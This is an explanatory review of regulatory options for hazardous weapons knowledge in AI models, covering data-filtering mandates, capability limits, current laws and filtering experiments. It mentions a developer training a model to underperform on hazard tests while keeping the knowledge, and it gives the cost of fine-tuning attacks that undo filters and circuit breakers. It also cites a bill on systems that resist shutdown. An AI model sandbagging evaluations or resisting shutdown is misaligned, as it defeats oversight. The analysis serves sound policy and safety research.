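# Regulating hazardous knowledge in AI models: required data filtering or limits on capability

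## Two ways to regulate dangerous knowledge in AI models

Large AI models learn from text on almost every subject, and a small part of it is relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Hazardous knowledge is information in a model that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with these weapons. By 2025, some developers thought their models might contain enough of it to be dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them. Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or make such weapons, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

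A legislature that wants to act on this can name a method that developers must use, or it can set a result that their models must meet. A drafter might write either of these clauses, with the same aim in mind:

> Clause A. Before training a model, a developer shall remove from the training data all material that Schedule 1 defines as weapons-related.
>
> Clause B. A developer shall not release a model whose score on the hazardous-capability tests in Schedule 2 exceeds the level stated there.

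Clause A is a filtering requirement, which obliges developers to remove material containing hazardous knowledge from their training data before training starts. Scholars of regulation call this a technology standard because it names the method. Clause B is a capability limit, which caps a model's measured hazardous capability. It is a performance standard, a rule that sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. An inspector would ask for the data and the filter's records under clause A, and for the finished model and enough time to test it under clause B.

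### How knowledge gets into a model

A developer first collects a huge number of documents from across the internet and cleans them up. In pretraining, the developer runs these documents through a neural network, a web of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the network's mistakes. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training, which uses less computing power, then shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

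This process doesn't produce a list of facts that an editor could later delete. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but the knowledge tends to remain in the model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to suppress such capabilities and found that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid them. This explains the interest in keeping hazardous material out of the training data.

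The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the training data for telltale terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology close to weapons work. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. For the rest, the team trained a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document is hazardous. Documents that scored above a chosen cut-off were excluded. The classifier was needed because a word like "pathogen" appears in both weapons literature and advice on farm hygiene. Running it took under 1% of the computing that went into training.

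The team could also skip the classifier and remove every document that the word search flagged. In the last phase of training, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents, this removed 9.36% of them, compared with 4.96% with the classifier. Clause A requires the removal of "all" weapons-related material, and a cautious developer might well read that as requiring removal of everything flagged, which would include a good deal of ordinary biology.

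Clause B depends on a capability evaluation, a systematic test of what a model can do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. O'Brien and colleagues used the benchmark WMDP-Bio, for which experts wrote multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Such a score is a proxy for the danger that worries legislators, and it can overstate or understate that danger. Models often do better on benchmarks than in practical work, a mismatch that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A score can also be too low, because drawing out the most a model can do, known as elicitation, takes effort, and testers find only what their methods can reveal. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on their own models give only a lower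 bound on the worst case, since a different attack might draw out more.

How much harm an error does depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through an app or a programming interface. It can monitor requests, block dangerous answers, and correct a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Such models are very useful to researchers and small firms that could not afford pretraining, and they let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. But anyone can also remove the safeguards in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so people drafting regulation cannot treat them as harmless or marginal.

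### Four designs for a rule

Clauses A and B are not the only options. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of safety rules for dangerous industries, at the request of the federal pipeline regulator. The committee thought the usual labels for rules were confusing. Some officials call a cap on emissions "performance-based", while others use the term for a requirement to write a safety plan. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the study, sorts rules by two distinctions instead. A rule can require a means (a specific action) or an end (a specific result). It can also target one contributor to the problem (the micro level) or the problem as a whole (the macro level).

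| Design | Usual name | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Technology standard, "prescriptive" rule | Put up a hazard sign in a set colour scheme | Remove listed weapons material from the training data |
| Micro-ends | Performance standard | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Release no model that scores above a set level on a hazard test |
| Macro-means | Management-based rule | Find the hazards at each stage of meat processing, and plan controls for them | Analyse how a model could help someone cause mass harm, plan against it, and keep records |
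| Macro-ends | General duty, liability | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards | Pay for any mass harm that the model helps someone cause |

A filtering requirement is a micro-means rule because it prescribes an action, and that action addresses only one contributor to the danger, the model's training data. A developer could comply fully and still end up with a dangerous product. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can use hazardous information when a search tool supplies it.

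A capability limit is a micro-ends rule because it applies to a model's test score, an intermediate measure, rather than to the harm itself. For a catastrophe to follow, someone with the intent must get hold of the model, turn its answers into a working weapon, and use it. The limit is closer to the harm than the filter is, but it protects people only as far as the score tracks the danger. The National Academies' chapter *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018) warns regulators about the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where it is easiest to see. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, so regulators could rely on them even if they track the danger poorly.

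The line between the two designs can also blur in practice. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90%. On paper engine makers remained free to comply however they liked, but only catalytic converters could do the job at the time, so most of them had to fit catalytic converters. If filtering turned out to be the only way to get an open-weight model under the cap in clause B, then clause B would work as a filtering requirement too, at least until someone invented an alternative. (Environmental law also has a deliberate halfway form, the technology-derived limit, a number set at what a known method achieves without requiring that method.)

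### When each design works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when a regulator should prefer one design over another, starting from the cost of information. If a government could learn everything for free, any design would work. It could write a fully detailed technology standard and revise it with every new invention, or it could put an exact price on every unit of harm. Real governments have to pay for information, so the choice depends on what a given regulator can find out at a reasonable cost.

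In Coglianese and Lazer's account, two things matter most: how cheaply the regulator can measure the results of what firms do, and how alike firms are, both with one another and over time. Where measurement is cheap and accurate, a performance standard is viable and will usually work better than a technology standard, because each firm can look for its own least costly way to comply. Where most firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, a regulator can find one good remedy and require everyone to use it. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ, they favour a management-based rule, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and document what it has done. Such a rule draws on the firm's knowledge of its own operations, which is better than any official's.

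Oil and gas pipelines provide an example of each, according to the National Academies. Steel pipe corrodes from the outside. Engineers understand why, and a weak electric current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so US regulators require every operator to install the equipment. Pipes can also split under too much pressure. How much a pipe can bear depends on the steel, the wall thickness and the method of manufacture, so the regulator provides a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the combination. People also damage pipelines by digging or ploughing into them, a risk that varies with who lives and works nearby. Every operator must take part in a call-before-you-dig system and also write a damage-prevention programme for its own area.

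Under management-based rules, a firm may write a good plan and then carry on as before, which is why Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of this design "just potential." There is some evidence that firms do act on their plans. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and in one survey about 80% of facilities said they had put at least some of their projects into effect, though these are the firms' own reports. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the National Academies study, add in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that such rules do not require a firm to show that risk has fallen, and that a firm would struggle to show this for rare disasters anyway. Inspectors also need more skill to judge a plan than to go through a checklist, and the US pipeline regulator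 has had trouble hiring and keeping people who can do it. This design may still suit AI well if the conditions for both simpler designs are not met.

### Three questions to put to a draft

Clause B works only if the regulator can measure the result. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that performance standards can work badly, and even create new problems, when nobody can properly define, measure or monitor performance. His examples in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) include fraud, such as Volkswagen's evasion of US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. They also include American medicine makers who complied honestly with a standard for child-resistant containers, but whose packaging was also hard for adults to open, so many frustrated adults left the bottles open. An AI developer under clause B might remove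 the hazardous knowledge, or it might train the model to do badly on the questions in Schedule 2 and leave the knowledge otherwise intact. Both models would pass, and a regulator who could not tell them apart would be limiting test scores more than capability.

Clause A requires the same method of every developer, although developers give their models knowledge in different ways. Some pretrain on web pages. Others use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and a filter designed for web pages may not work well on those outputs. Many firms start from somebody else's open-weight model and never handle the pretraining data. Methods also change quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a clause that covers only pretraining data could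 miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. A drafter can partly address this by widening the definition of training data, but each widening makes it less likely that a single procedure fits everyone. Some small developers could still prefer a prescribed method. The National Academies found that small pipeline companies tended to prefer exact instructions, which told them what to do and spared them an engineering study, while large ones wanted flexibility.

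Coglianese and Lazer's conditions do not include whether a failure can be undone, perhaps because regulators in the industries they studied could usually count on some remedy. Under the US food rules they describe, a meat plant that finds a hazard out of control has to fix the cause and keep the affected product off the market. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it in this way. Hosting sites can take the files down, which will stop casual users, but determined ones will have kept copies. The National Academies do count severe consequences among the factors in choosing a regulatory design, and they consider liability after the event unacceptable on its own where the harm can be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a capability limit for open-weight models is of little use if the tests happen after release, or if earlier tests give the wrong result.

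Clause A has a similar problem. A developer that learns late that its filter let too much through may have to repeat the expensive pretraining, though it can at least do so if it has not yet released the model. The developer of a closed model can also add safeguards or withdraw the model after release if a better test finds a problem. This works only while the weights stay secret, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as one whose weights were published. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

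## What AI laws and codes require today

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States contains anything like clause A or clause B. Nearly all of them are management-based rules for the largest developers, and Illinois also requires those developers to pay an outsider to check their compliance. China is the exception, with a standard that calls for developers to filter all their training data and includes numbers for inspectors to check against. However, the content it targets is mostly political, discriminatory or unlawful, and it has no separate category for weapons knowledge.

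### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. These companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and independent experts prepared the text, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The safety chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

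Signing the Code doesn't give a company certainty that it complies with the Act, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code therefore falls short of a deemed-to-satisfy route, a method the law accepts as sufficient proof that a firm has met a performance standard.

Under Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, signatories promise mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance when people retrain the model or trick it with crafted prompts. The first of eight examples is "filtering and cleaning training data". The measure illustrates this with data that might teach a model bad habits, such as producing misleading records of its own reasoning, rather than with hazardous knowledge. Signatories are not required to filter and can choose another mitigation on the list, such as monitoring what users ask, training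 the model to refuse, or limiting access to vetted users.

Developers of open-weight models have less choice in practice, because their mitigations have to suit the way they release the model. Monitoring and trained refusals offer little protection once anyone can download and retrain the model, so filtering training data is one of the few measures on the list that might still work after release. The AI Office, the EU body that receives signatories' reports, could reasonably ask such a developer why it had not filtered, though the developer could point to any other measure that works equally well after release.

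The developer also sets the acceptable level of risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. The signatory states in advance which protections it will need at each tier. Each tier is therefore a capability threshold, which triggers further duties when the model reaches it but does not forbid the model. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, partly because its testers may not have found everything the model can do.

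Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have found its risks acceptable. This is close to clause B, except that the developer writes Schedule 2. The Code requires the tiers to be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office a ground for objecting to lax ones, but it sets no numerical standard for judging them.

Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed, gives the results of the relevant evaluations, and explains how testers elicited the model's abilities. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already known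 to be safe. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, though these measures do little about weights that are already public.

### Three American states

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework. SB 53, a weaker law enacted in 2025, follows their report. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to the official digest, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, the most advanced ones. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer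 must also send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The amended Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might eventually use those powers to specify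 what a framework must contain.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this a significant step beyond the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. It also says that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a firm just over the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027,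 and the framework and audit duties start in 2028.

All three laws are macro-means rules, and they let the developer decide whether to filter its data and how much capability is too much. The Illinois law addresses Coglianese and Lazer's worry that companies will not follow their plans, because an auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised. But a developer that made weak promises can still pass the audit.

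The developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these state laws as "a de facto national compliance standard".

Federal guidance also exists, but only in draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the federal standards agency NIST, issued a second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) and took comments until March 2025. The draft offers voluntary practices for anticipating and measuring misuse, and for managing the risk before a model is released. According to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), the safeguards suggested with the first draft included filtering training data. Such guidance could matter even though it is voluntary, because a California developer has to explain how it approaches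 national standards. If the final NIST text recommended filtering, the developer would find it awkward to leave that recommendation unaddressed.

### China's filtering requirement

The closest equivalent to clause A in any major jurisdiction is a Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Under the standard, "all training data shall be filtered before being used for training." Developers may use keywords, classifiers, manual spot checks or other means. The standard defines training data as everything that serves directly as input for training. This includes the stages after pretraining, so the standard avoids one of the gaps in a clause that covers only pretraining.

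Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, the developer must take a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and discard any source that exceeds 5%. It then filters the remaining data.

An appendix suggests how an assessor can check the result. The assessor randomly selects at least 4,000 items of each type of data for people to read, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of the total volume, and at least 98% must pass. A dataset could therefore pass with 160 bad items in a manual sample of 4,000, a standard far too loose for material as rare as weapons instructions. The appendix also suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

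Weapons instructions are not what the authors had in mind. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 types of content, in four groups:

- content contrary to "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, ethnic hatred and pornography
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation

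The first group includes the promotion of terrorism and anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so it would probably cover some weapons manuals. It would not clearly cover a journal article on how a virus spreads between mammals, even if the article helped someone make a weapon. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the categories fit that purpose.

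China combines a technology standard for the data with a performance standard for the model's answers. To test the answers, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, the 29 above and two for inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Assessors put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Other question banks test refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer, including ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture and politics.

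A regulator would learn little about hazardous knowledge from either half. The output test measures how a model responds to prepared questions, without first trying to remove its refusals. A model that knew how to make a nerve agent and reliably declined to explain it would do well. The standard also limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, but not how much harmless material the data filter may wrongly remove. A developer can therefore delete as much training data as it likes to be safe. That may do little harm when the target is pornography, but it would do more in biology.

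The standard's legal force is less clear than its wording. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. However, according to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European readers, an earlier version set the benchmark for the security assessment under China's rules on generative AI. The compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions argues that recommended standards become obligations in practice once regulators refer to them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the text, says in its introductory note that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

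### Washington

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. President Donald Trump's administration has so far put much of its effort into limiting state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

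The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state rules for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill introduced in July would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety, much as the states require.

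Unlike the state laws, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is a macro-ends power because the test is the overall danger, which the Secretary would have to judge without a set score.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would leave stricter state laws in place and give developers disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 while Trump remains president, so it is hard to say which parts could become law.

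Government testing is still at the proposal stage in Congress. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead the testing and verification of models. In the House, Ted Lieu is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Either could supply the measurements that clause B needs, but a capability limit also requires someone to decide which results count as failures, and neither proposal has published criteria for that yet.

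The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a capability limit. It would prohibit the release of systems with certain abilities. Crowell & Moring mention speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut them down, but they do not mention knowledge of weapons.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The shutdown power would help with a closed model but do very little about an open-weight one.

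Warner wants government to do the measuring, and others also want outside standards. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will enter Congress in January, calls for independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Other proposals would mostly have developers write and publish their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act as introduced broadly takes this approach, as does a proposal by Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

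The technology industry cares at least as much about who makes the rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one approach that companies can follow in all 50 states, and has warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite lawsuits. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on a December panel with Schruers and Fiefia, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. People on both sides of this debate have hardly mentioned training data.

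| Instrument | Design | Training-data filtering | Capability | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Management-based | One example among eight mitigations | Developer sets its own tiers and stops if it finds the risk unacceptable | AI Office reads reports; outside evaluators get access |
| California SB 53 | Management-based | Left to the developer | No cap; developer publishes its approach | State office receives risk summaries; no required audit |
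| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Management-based | Left to the developer | No cap; developer follows its published framework | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Management-based, with audit | Left to the developer | No cap | Independent auditor each year; Attorney General enforces |
| NIST misuse guidance (voluntary draft) | Management-based | A suggested safeguard in the first draft | Developer measures misuse risk before release | Nobody |
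| China GB/T 45654 (recommended) | Technology standard plus performance standard | Required for all training data; weapons knowledge not a listed category | No cap on hazardous capability; 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable | Provider, outside assessors and regulators |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Management-based, with emergency power | No known duty | No score; Commerce can halt work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent auditors; Secretary of Commerce |
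| SAFE AI Act (proposal) | Testing process; no published limit | No known duty | NIST-led tests | NIST |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Closest to a capability limit | No known duty | Bans release of systems with listed abilities | A new federal agency |

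## What filtering training data does to dangerous capabilities

Clause A makes sense only if a model trained without weapons-related material is less able to help with weapons. Researchers test this by training two models the same way, except that one gets filtered data, and comparing them. Because pretraining is expensive, the published experiments use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

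Four studies matter most here. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained the largest models of known size. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text instead, because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous capability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied specialised biological models, which learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use these models to make predictions,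 such as how a mutation will change a protein.

| Study | Largest model | What the team removed | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons work | Multiple-choice questions (WMDP-Bio) |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", no figure given | Information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions (WMDP) |
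| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Prediction of medical text, exam questions, free answers to health questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Proteins from viruses | Prediction of hidden parts of a protein, of the effects of mutations, and of which parts touch |

### How much knowledge disappears

The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, but a program that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the team never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer the model rates as most likely. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and O'Brien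 and colleagues describe their best results on the multiple-choice questions as close to chance too.

Anthropic's result was much weaker. The filter cut the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the points above chance, and the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7. The calculation is sound, but it also means the model kept two-thirds of the measured knowledge. The results probably differ partly because the teams were willing to remove different amounts of data. Chen and colleagues report the result for a cut-off at which the model's scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, and dropped more than 8% of their pretraining documents.

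The Anthropic team also found that an accurate classifier does not guarantee a good filter. It tested several ways of spotting weapons material on documents written by a language model. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of the forbidden content and ask it to judge each document. This took too much computation to run on the whole training set, so the team combined it with a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the test documents. A regulator who checked only the classifier's accuracy on those documents would have picked the wrong filter.

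Both teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time, because hazardous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless texts. For example, an article on genetically modified crops might contain two sentences about vaccines, and a document filter would have to keep or discard the whole article. The stronger of their filter's two versions replaces each medical token with a blank marker and leaves the rest of the document in place.

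They measured the effect as a "compute slowdown". A 30-fold slowdown means that a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. For their largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they differed clearly when they had to answer common health questions in their own words. A language model that graded these answers rated those from token-filtered models ten to twenty times less correct than those from the unfiltered model, while document filtering did less damage.

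This is strong evidence that filtering can remove a subject from a small model. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because medicine is a large field with its own journals and vocabulary, while weapons-relevant biology is hard to separate from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model good at medicine. Some influential passages may not look medical.

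### What else the model loses

All four teams checked whether filtering damaged abilities that people want to keep, and found little harm. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, a standard exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics, and looked separately at high-school and college biology. Their two-stage filter did no notable damage, but a version without the classifier slightly lowered MMLU scores. Because the models performed so well without a tenth of their data, the team came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much.

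Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering reduced performance most in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to weapons. At the cut-off they chose, scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, though the mathematics results were noisy. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other subjects. Filtering barely changed the protein models' performance on non-viral proteins, and the largest filtered model got slightly better at predicting which parts of those proteins touch.

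A developer can also repair some of the damage from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents their two-stage filter removed with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model was still trained on about as much science. A law that required only removal would not ensure that developers do this. But none of these tests shows what a working scientist would lose. A model of this size knows little research-level virology even without filtering, so a college-level test cannot show whether a filtered commercial model would still be useful in a vaccine laboratory.

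The kind of filter can also affect how well later safety training works, as well as what the model knows. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else, as a developer might train a chatbot to decline questions about weapons. Models trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model and declined health questions about twice as often. The document-filtered model learned it badly and declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

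### Larger models

Two of the studies trained models of several sizes, and in both the filter had more effect on the larger ones. Rathi and Radford found this for text models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion. As an unfiltered protein model grows, it gets better at predicting mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered model made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only about 36% (with a wide margin of error) on viral ones, so the missing data would have helped the larger model more.

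The effect of filtering varied widely between viral families. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For the influenza family it barely changed. The unfiltered models had been best at modelling retrovirus sequences, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A rule that requires filtering for a list of pathogens may therefore reduce capability a lot for some of them and hardly at all for others. When the team removed only some viral families, performance on the others mostly held up, so a short list would protect against little beyond the pathogens on it.

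These results may not hold for the largest models on the market. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through the filter, or from a handful of examples that a user supplies. They also mislabelled some tokens on purpose and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the cut-off, which raises recall, the share of unwanted material that the filter catches. But the filter then removed more harmless text, and the models performed worse overall.

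Some developers of biological models already filter their data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This substantially weakened the model's predictions about mutations in viruses but did little damage elsewhere. Another team later retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of its dual-use abilities, which serve both medicine and weapons. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the lost ability the retraining restored. Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the older ESM-2 design so that they could measure this recovery.

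### The price of undoing a filter

For open-weight models, a drafter also needs to know the tamper resistance, meaning how much work it takes to restore a removed capability by further training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers on the removed subjects. The models recovered some knowledge but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

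The team ran the same test on circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking had done slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it failed after a small amount of retraining, and it failed even when the retraining used Wikipedia text. Companies routinely retrain open-weight models on their own documents, so they could disable this safeguard by accident. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the Wikipedia text.

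Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering, the kind of filtering meant in clause A. They compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a model after pretraining. Restoring the medical ability of their largest models took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

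Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered protein models on the missing viral proteins and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent. At every model size, recovery took less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. The team concluded that filtering is moderately effective but "not durable" against people with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

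Yet the same paper describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. The two statements are consistent because the first gives an absolute cost and the second compares methods. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used about $50 of computing, or half a cent per step. At that rate, the few hundred steps that defeat most other safeguards cost a dollar or two. Filtering therefore makes an attack twenty to thirty times more expensive, which is a large improvement over those safeguards, but $50 is still a small sum.

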